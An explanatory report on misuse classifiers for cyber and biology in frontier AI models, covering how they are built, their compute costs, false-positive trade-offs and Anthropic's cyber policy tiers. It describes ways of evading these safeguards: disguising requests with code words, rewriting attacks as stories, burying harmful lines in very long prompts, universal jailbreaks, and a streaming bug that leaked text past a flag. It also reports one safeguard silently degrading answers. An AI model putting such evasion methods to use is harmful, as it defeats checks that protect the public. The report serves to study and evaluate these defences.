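# Misuse classifiers for cyber-offence and biology in frontier AI models: coverage, false positives and known bypasses

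## What misuse classifiers are and why developers added them

A misuse classifier is an automated detector that runs alongside an AI model and flags or blocks exchanges in a specific area of harm. It is separate from the model that writes the answers, and is usually a smaller AI system that decides whether an exchange falls within the area the developer wants to block. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, use these classifiers mainly against cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both run such classifiers on their current flagship models.

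Misuse classifiers have a hard job because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning it is useful to attackers as well as to defenders and researchers. An engineer repairing a flaw in a web server and a criminal trying to break in through it may type the same question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave dual use as one reason for the model's new safeguards. The other was uplift, meaning what a model adds to a person's ability beyond existing tools such as a search engine. Blocking a model that only repeats search results protects almost nobody. Anthropic judged that its newest models offered more than that in both cybersecurity and biology.

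### The layers of protection

Classifiers are one of four layers of safeguards. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The finished model then declines many of them on its own. This layer is vulnerable to jailbreaks, or bypasses, which are ways of using a model that get past its safeguards. Refusing is only one of the behaviours that training instils, and people keep finding ways of asking that don't trigger it.

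The next layer consists of real-time classifiers, which check an exchange as it happens and can stop an answer before it reaches the user. In the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a detector that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. After a block, the system may refuse outright or use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model. At launch, Claude's own website and apps sent flagged Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Programmers who called the model from their own software got a refusal with a reason attached, unless they had switched the fallback on.

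Offline monitoring checks stored traffic after the fact. Checking one exchange at a time can miss attacks spread across many requests that each look harmless. Partly for this reason, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days. Customers objected. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* records that, with the next version, the company let eligible businesses use the model with no data retention while it prepared a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud.

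The outermost layer is control over who gets access. A developer can vet organisations and give the ones it trusts a less restricted model. It can also tighten the limits for people it distrusts. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, where the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests.

### What a classifier adds when refusal training fails

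Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the company's first-generation classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have beaten refusal training. This figure applies to a particular set of attacks, and people who study a classifier and adapt to it may succeed more often.

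Refusal training has improved a good deal since then. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and some requests will fail however often a person repeats them, so this calculation is only a rough guide to why developers want a second barrier. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from attacks on the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production.

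In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risk, tested OpenAI's next flagship model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants that OpenAI supplied with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading the checks meant to catch dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused even without the classifiers. Every variant with full production safeguards consistently refused the task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

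So refusal training had become less effective from one model to the next, and the other safeguards made up for it. Outside evaluators would not have seen the fault with every layer running. SecureBio's testers found it only because OpenAI let them switch one layer off.

A classifier is also quicker to change than a model. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier on 1 July, after it was withdrawn in June 2026.

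A misuse classifier only screens use of the model through the developer's own service, and the model itself retains its dangerous abilities. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, could use those abilities without the classifier. Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

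### Right and wrong blocks

Every exchange is either harmful or harmless under the developer's policy, and the classifier either blocks it or lets it through. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. A false positive is a request that the policy allows but the classifier blocks. These classifiers typically give each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts.

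Suppose a model handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and one in a thousand of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Correct block: 95 | Miss (false negative): 5 |
| Harmless | False positive: about 1,000 | Correct pass: about 998,900 |

Because harmful requests are rare, more than nine in ten blocks fall on harmless requests, even though the classifier correctly allows 99.9% of harmless requests. If the developer lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 99% but the system blocks 1% of harmless exchanges, it catches four more harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on what the four exchanges would have led to, so requests for help with a simple script call for a different threshold from requests for steps towards a pandemic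 pathogen.

A developer's count of false positives means little unless the reader knows which policy the developer counted against. Developers sometimes block probably harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries and described the legitimate ones it caught as false positives, although the classifier was doing what the company had set it to do.

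Some misses are also more serious than others. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one blocked task or a few, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks in an area, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one can do harm on a larger scale without having to bypass the safeguards again for each task. A universal jailbreak for cyber tasks may not work for biology.

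### From weapons of mass destruction to software exploits

Developers first adopted the practice for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2025 Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of the most tightly restricted chemical agents. In June 2025 OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards for biology as its models approached the level of ability defined as High in its safety framework. Anthropic has since put blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models.

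Cyber classifiers followed in 2026. In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did. In April, Anthropic decided that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too risky for general release, and gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted, the company put a model of the same class on general sale with new classifiers.

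Developers were in a hurry because models had learned to write working exploits. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to take control of the machine running the software. Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had built a test of this skill from flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model receives 50 categories of crash, with examples found by an older Claude model, and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine. It has to work out which crashes it can exploit, then build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The test runs five trials per category, or 250 in all.

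Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of the 250 trials, or 88.4%. Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, in 8.8%. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register but seldom turned that into a complete exploit.

The test is easier than a real attack because it supplies the crashes and leaves out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page. The 88.4% therefore doesn't show how often Mythos 5 could break into somebody's computer. The comparison between models is more informative than the score itself, because all three used the same supporting software. The newest succeeded ten times as often as the one already on public sale. The gap between the two product lines has persisted, with Mythos 5.1 well ahead of the newer Claude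 Opus 5 on this test and almost every other cyber test that Anthropic reported for it.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic responded to that gap by selling one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 went to the general public with the new classifiers in place. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards, which would have hindered their work. For the same reason, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber safeguards still on.

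The Firefox comparison matters for Fable 5 because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cyber classifiers fire. A user who wanted Mythos-level help then gets help from Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8% in that comparison. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests, and concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond Opus 4.8. But Anthropic notes that its published comparison of Fable 5 on these tasks involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so the conclusion is sound for users who ask plainly but does not yet cover users who attack the classifiers.

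In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the model performed effectively as Mythos 5 does. Someone who gets a forbidden request past the classifiers is therefore using the stronger model, limited only by its refusal training and the chance that offline monitoring will detect the misuse later. If Anthropic had instead released a weaker model to the public, a successful jailbreak would have provided only that model's help.

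Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, and organisations apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable, the public model, has been allowed to look for flaws in software since version 5.1. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that version 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research tasks. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers the biological ones.

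OpenAI's current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were released on 17 November 2026. The company rates both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without human help. SecureBio's tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra has biology classifiers separate from the model. In September, OpenAI described cyber safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that combined refusal training, classifiers and offline detection. It also planned to limit that model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to defenders admitted through the Daybreak Blue programme.

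### What a judge of such a system has to ask

Someone evaluating a misuse classifier can start with what it sees and at what point it can stop an answer. The next questions are which steps of a cyberattack and which kinds of biological work it blocks, how many harmless requests it also stops, and how legitimate professionals get exemptions. For pre-release testing, the evaluator can ask who attacked the system, for how long, and with what access. If a test produced no harmful answers, the evaluator can also ask how much that proves about the next thousand requests, or about an attacker whose methods the testers never tried. For a reported bypass, the questions are how much it unlocked, how much work it took, and whether an older or freely available model could have given the same help.

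## How the classifiers are built and run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turned written rules into its first Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard against CBRN weapons. Anthropic has since replaced most of the parts, but it still makes the training data in much the same way.

### From written rules to a trained detector

Anthropic calls the rules a constitution. One published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. It allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. A classifier that has learned only what to forbid refuses too much, so the rules must also cover what is allowed. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and regenerate the training examples.

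The team wrote the examples using a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. This model generated queries for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model removed any refusals.

The next step is augmentation, which multiplies the examples by varying them. Attackers rarely ask for what they want in plain English, so the team translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. The team also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and used it to generate new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. The team then added a large pool of harmless questions and answers from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

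The team used this data to fine-tune two language models, which means training existing models further for one narrow task. The input classifier read the user's prompt, and the output classifier read the answer as the guarded model wrote it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chatbot users see the tokens as they appear. A classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay the whole response or act after the user had seen it. So at each token the output classifier estimated whether the full answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold.

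Training for this job means penalising bad guesses made from partial text. For an answer of T tokens, the quantity that training minimises is:

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p(T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p(T′) is the estimated probability of harm after the first T′ tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as p(T′) moves away from y. The first term, weighted by λ, continues to train the classifier on ordinary text prediction, which guards against overfitting.

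A cut-off can't take back the tokens already on the user's screen, and it works only if the software stops sending text once the classifier flags an answer. During testing of the prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. One tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answer and this error had let more text through.

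The version that Anthropic considered practical used classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, with a constitution about chemical weapons. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model and raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues called these increases compatible with deployment, but a year later an Anthropic team that included several of the same researchers wrote that they had made the system less practical to deploy.

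### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the first design, in which each of the two classifiers read only half of the conversation. Attackers had learned to disguise requests and answers so that neither half looked harmful on its own.

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the user's input. It processes the prompt first and then the answer in small batches of tokens, keeping the prompt in context. An answer full of innocent-sounding code words is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the message that set up the code. The team needed no special training for this, because its existing input classifier worked when given the whole exchange.

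In red-team tests, serious bypasses per attempt fell by more than half. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now read the outputs as well as the inputs. Most of the later work aimed to reduce that compute.

### The probe

The largest saving came from using work the guarded model had already done. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model normally uses them once and discards them. A probe is a small, cheap classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

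score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe on every layer at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. Earlier work at Anthropic, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

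Two adjustments made the probe good enough for production. A single odd word can raise the score, so the team averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. In deployment, the probe uses a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The team made the other adjustment because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even though harmful exchanges often start innocently. If training penalized the probe for scoring those openings as harmless, the probe would learn to treat all such openings as suspicious. The team therefore weighted each position in proportion to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. High-scoring positions then count heavily, while low-scoring openings count for almost nothing. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes confident false alarms. This suits a live system,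 in which one flag stops the rest of the answer.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a drawback for a system meant to screen biology requests for misuse.

Anthropic argues that attackers can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal activations. The researchers measured something narrower. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two ordinary classifiers did. Their mistakes overlapped less, so combining them caught more attacks than either caught alone.

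### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens each exchange, and one that uses more runs only on the exchanges the first one flags. The first classifier can have a low threshold because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

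final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, which are zero when harm and no harm are equally likely and rise with the estimated chance of harm. The second-stage classifier can reverse the probe's result only if its score is far enough in the opposite direction. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75, which is still on the harmful side. If the classifier gives −5, the combined score is −0.60, which is on the harmless side.

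The average compute a cascade uses per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the escalation rate times the second stage's compute. Anthropic's first cascade, which had no probe, used a screening model that needed about a third as much compute as the second stage, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. Screening accounted for about 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

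A probe reduces the first term to almost zero. The production system escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so it used an average of 0.055 units of compute, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used. Newer models and other engineering improvements had already reduced that cascade's compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. Together, the two reductions give the reported cut of about 40-fold.

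| System | Added compute (first design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier (production) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the first design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, 3.5% of that increase would be about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates the new design's overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

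Anthropic also advertises the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The table suggests that the cascade and the probe account for little of that drop. The team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, after they had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The production system refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

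The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic for a month without acting on the scores. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe would have sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 50. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries in its announcement, but the figure in the paper includes every refused query, including any that were rightly refused. The false-positive rate across all traffic is therefore no higher than 0.05%. It could be far higher for chemists and biologists, whose questions are much closer to the forbidden ones.

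Counting arithmetic operations understates how much probes slow a model down. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much a cyber probe slowed Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. Users received each token only after the probe had scored it. When 64 people used the model at once and the probe shared one of the model's four chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth chip to itself, output fell by 0.6%.

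### Choosing the threshold

The same study shows what a developer gains and loses by moving the threshold. Alfano and colleagues divided long conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled the passages separately. They then tried two thresholds. The strict one was meant to flag at most 1% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless conversations, and the loose one at most 5%. On new data, the probe gave these results:

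| Share flagged | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful passages (recall) | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless passages | 1.59% | 10.83% |
| Conversations containing harm (recall) | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Entirely harmless conversations | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The loose setting caught about 7,000 more harmful passages in the test set and wrongly flagged about 8,500 more harmless ones. About a fifth of the test passages were harmful. Real traffic contains far less harm, so the trade-off there would be worse. If the rates for conversations and coding sessions carry over, loosening the threshold for a million coding sessions, 100 of them attacks, would catch about 14 more attacks and interrupt about 4,700 more harmless sessions.

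The rate of false alarms also depends on which harmless text the developer counts. At the loose setting, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of the false alarms from the first group, many appeared to be harmful. The labels came from a language model, which had apparently missed them.

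Google chose its threshold with an explicit formula. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, picked the setting with the lowest weighted average error on a validation set, using these weights:

- 50 for flagging ordinary requests that have nothing to do with cyberattacks
- 5 for missing an attack
- 2 for flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack

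They reason that because real attacks are very rare, a system should almost never disturb ordinary users but can occasionally block a security question. In the final test, the probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of short, plainly worded attacks. Security professionals bear most of the false positives under this policy.

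### The cyber safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic first used the probe-and-classifier design for weapons, then applied it to hacking. On Fable 5, the first detector is a probe that takes little compute, and a trained language-model classifier makes the final decision, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The training examples included real violations of the cyber rules and attacks generated by Anthropic's automated red teams. Anthropic weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself, running commands and reading the results.

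Long tasks are harder to monitor than single questions because a session may contain hours of legitimate work and a few harmful commands, and a useful classifier has to react when those commands occur. Reflection AI's experiments suggest that performance depends heavily on how the training data is labelled. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per passage or one label per conversation, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The passage-trained probe scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, compared with 0.64 for the conversation-trained probe. The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm at all, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. A detector that is good at reviewing conversations afterwards could therefore be poor at interrupting them.

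Even the better probe was often late. At the loose setting, the first alarm came within the first harmful passage in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations and before it in another 279. It came afterwards in 795 (28%), and there was no alarm in the other 168. These figures are for Reflection's probe on Reflection's model. The same breakdown would be useful for Fable 5, because high recall over whole sessions can include alarms raised after the model has already helped.

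Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch, moving staff from other teams. The system card says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make the detectors more precise later.

### After a flag

Claude's own apps automatically fall back to an older Opus model, while software that calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's API gets a refusal by default. Developers can still get an answer by writing their own code to retry with another model, or by opting in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers, in which case the response records the switch. Some other Claude products have a fallback that can't be turned off and log it as an event in the session.

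Anyone testing Fable 5 needs those records. A tester who overlooks them may credit Fable with an answer that Opus wrote, or take a harmless Opus answer as evidence that Fable is safe. Refusals are easier to count but less pleasant for users.

Fable 5's new classifiers also cover two subjects outside cybersecurity and biology: attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI models. The safeguard on frontier AI development at first made the model less effective without telling the user. Silent degradation makes a classifier's mistakes very hard to find, because users don't notice them and so can't report them. After what the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described as "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests of this kind now go to an Opus model too. Willison welcomed the change but would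 have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### How OpenAI and Google do it

OpenAI's 2025 biology safeguards also had two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determined whether content was related to biology. Biological content then went to a slower monitor, which reasoned about whether it was dangerous. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

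A topic filter sends a lot of innocent material to the second stage, including biology students' homework, so its running cost depends on how many people ask about biology. However, the first-stage model doesn't have to judge intent. To get past it, an attacker has to hide the subject entirely, which is harder than making a dangerous request look respectable. The approach suits cybersecurity less well because so much ordinary programming touches on security.

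OpenAI has since also adopted probes. Alfano and colleagues' comparison of published designs includes one that OpenAI described in November 2026. It passes the activations through a small neural network, then weights the tokens by learned importance, with a decay over time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade that monitors the company's own models in internal use, looking for misbehaviour by the models rather than by customers. Probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and finally people.

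Google's published probes guard against cyber misuse and, unlike Anthropic's, monitor only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues developed them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from a single middle layer. Such a probe can act before the model starts its answer, but it cannot use the answer's content and so lacks the advantage that Anthropic gained from exchange classifiers. The researchers suggest probes on outputs for later work.

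The main problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change an average that large. Training on long prompts fixed most of this but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. The version they selected computes a weighted average for every ten-token window and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of those attacks after training only on short prompts.

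Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that it has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one are immediately classified as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't classify one as harmful by itself. Google's design avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but it leaves the probe's most confident mistakes uncorrected.

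Using the probe and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the error bars overlap. Google has put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. When another model rewrote the test attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%.

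## What it means to cover exploit development and multi-stage attacks

When a developer says its classifiers cover exploit development, it can mean three things. The activity may be *listed*, meaning the developer's policy names it as something to block. It may be *flagged*, meaning the classifier catches labelled examples of it in tests. Or it may be *stopped*, meaning the system cuts off an attempt at the whole task before the model has produced anything useful.

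A classifier can miss instances of an activity that it is listed as covering. Anthropic counts searching compiled programs for flaws as a violation, but according to the system card for Fable 5.1, the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 5 missed some examples in a test. A system can also fail to stop an activity that it flags, as the late alarms from Reflection AI's probe show.

Late flags matter a great deal in cybersecurity because a model may take hundreds of steps to build an exploit, and the early steps can help an attacker even if the model never finishes.

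### Anthropic's four tiers

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the policy it wants the model's cyber classifiers to enforce. The policy sorts cyber activity into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, copying out stolen data | Block |
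| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks, escaping from a virtual machine, security assessments of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
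| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware, education | Allow |

The tiers rank activities by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders. Even the prohibited tier includes work that defenders do. They regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network, for instance to test their alarms. Anthropic prohibits both anyway, because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

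In the high-risk tier, lawful and criminal versions of a task can look identical. For example, a contracted penetration tester and a criminal may run the same commands in the same order. A classifier that reads only the exchange cannot verify who is doing the work or who authorised it, because attackers can falsely claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole tier on the public model and gives vetted organisations a different model.

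The safety margin mostly affects the low-risk tier. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin helps the system catch high-risk requests that look milder than they are. It also prevents testers from working out the policy from the blocks alone, since a blocked request may be one that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

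The policy also lists subjects outside the cyber classifiers' scope, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, solving captchas, scraping websites and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic runs separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful. A deceptive email that delivers malware is prohibited use, but one that only asks the victim for money is out of scope, so a scam letter written by Fable 5 is not evidence that its cyber classifiers failed. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is also out of scope because Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

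Anthropic says these examples reflect how it currently intends the classifiers to behave, and warns that this may change. A coverage result needs a date and a model version, because a request that counted as harmful in June could be permitted in September.

### Where exploit development begins

Anthropic places exploit development in the high-risk tier and not among the prohibited uses because professionals write exploits to prove to a client that a flaw is serious. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits because a public report of a flaw, or the patch that repairs it, shows attackers where to look. A model that can turn patches into exploits leaves people who have not yet installed the patch less time to do so before they can be attacked.

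The policy is less clear-cut for the most basic exploit work. Programmers who fix a flaw often want an input that triggers it, so they can test the fix. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 permits the model to write such inputs in at least some circumstances. But an input that crashes a program can also be the starting point for an exploit. The classifiers have to allow inputs that cause a crash but block the work of turning that crash into control of the machine, which may follow within a few steps in the same session.

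### Finding flaws

Anthropic's policy has changed most on searching for flaws. Security specialists have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government takes the same position in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic cites both views to explain why it never meant to block all such searches.

For Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It wanted Fable to find and fix flaws that many models could find, and the classifiers to intervene when only top experts could normally find the flaw.

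This test is reasonable as a statement of purpose but very hard for a classifier to apply. Applying it exactly requires information that isn't in the exchange: what a search was about to find and whether rival models would have missed it. The classifier can at best look for signs of difficulty, and a developer that distrusts those signs will need a wide safety margin.

The test also depends on a comparison that changes with every release. Two of Anthropic's capability tests, which measure the models without the added safeguards, show how quickly it changes. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model receives a fully patched open-source program and one of about 830 places to start testing, spread across 228 projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. A crash that corrupts memory earns a low score, and taking control of the program's flow of execution earns the highest. The table shows these results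 alongside those from the Firefox test, in which the model is given crashes and must produce a working exploit.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: top score | Firefox 147: working exploit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 targets | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

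When Fable 5 launched, the model underneath its safeguards found flaws in noticeably more programs than Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best unrestricted product. Opus 5 closed that gap, so hardly any of Mythos 5's skill at finding flaws still counted as high uplift on this test, because a generally available model could do almost as well. Mythos 5 kept a large lead over Opus 5 in exploitation. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this difference as deliberate, since it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks.

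With Opus 5, Anthropic also adopted a simpler rule. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, its safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they permitted searches for flaws in source code at all access levels. They still blocked such searches in compiled binaries. Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026 with the same rule.

Programmers write source code, and compiling it produces a binary that computers can run but that lacks most of the original names and comments. People who maintain a program usually have its source code, while an outsider trying to break in often has only the binary. Anthropic therefore considers searching binaries for vulnerabilities to be more often an offensive technique, though it accepts that some people do it for innocent reasons.

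The new rule is much easier to apply because a classifier can usually detect which kind of material the model is working on, without estimating what rival models could find. But the form of the code is only a rough guide to who is asking. Much of the software that runs the internet is open source, so attackers can read it as easily as its maintainers can. A hospital that depends on a supplier's closed program may have good reason to check it but no access to the source. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favours companies that share only their binaries. Outsiders can't use the public model to look for flaws in such a product, whatever their intent.

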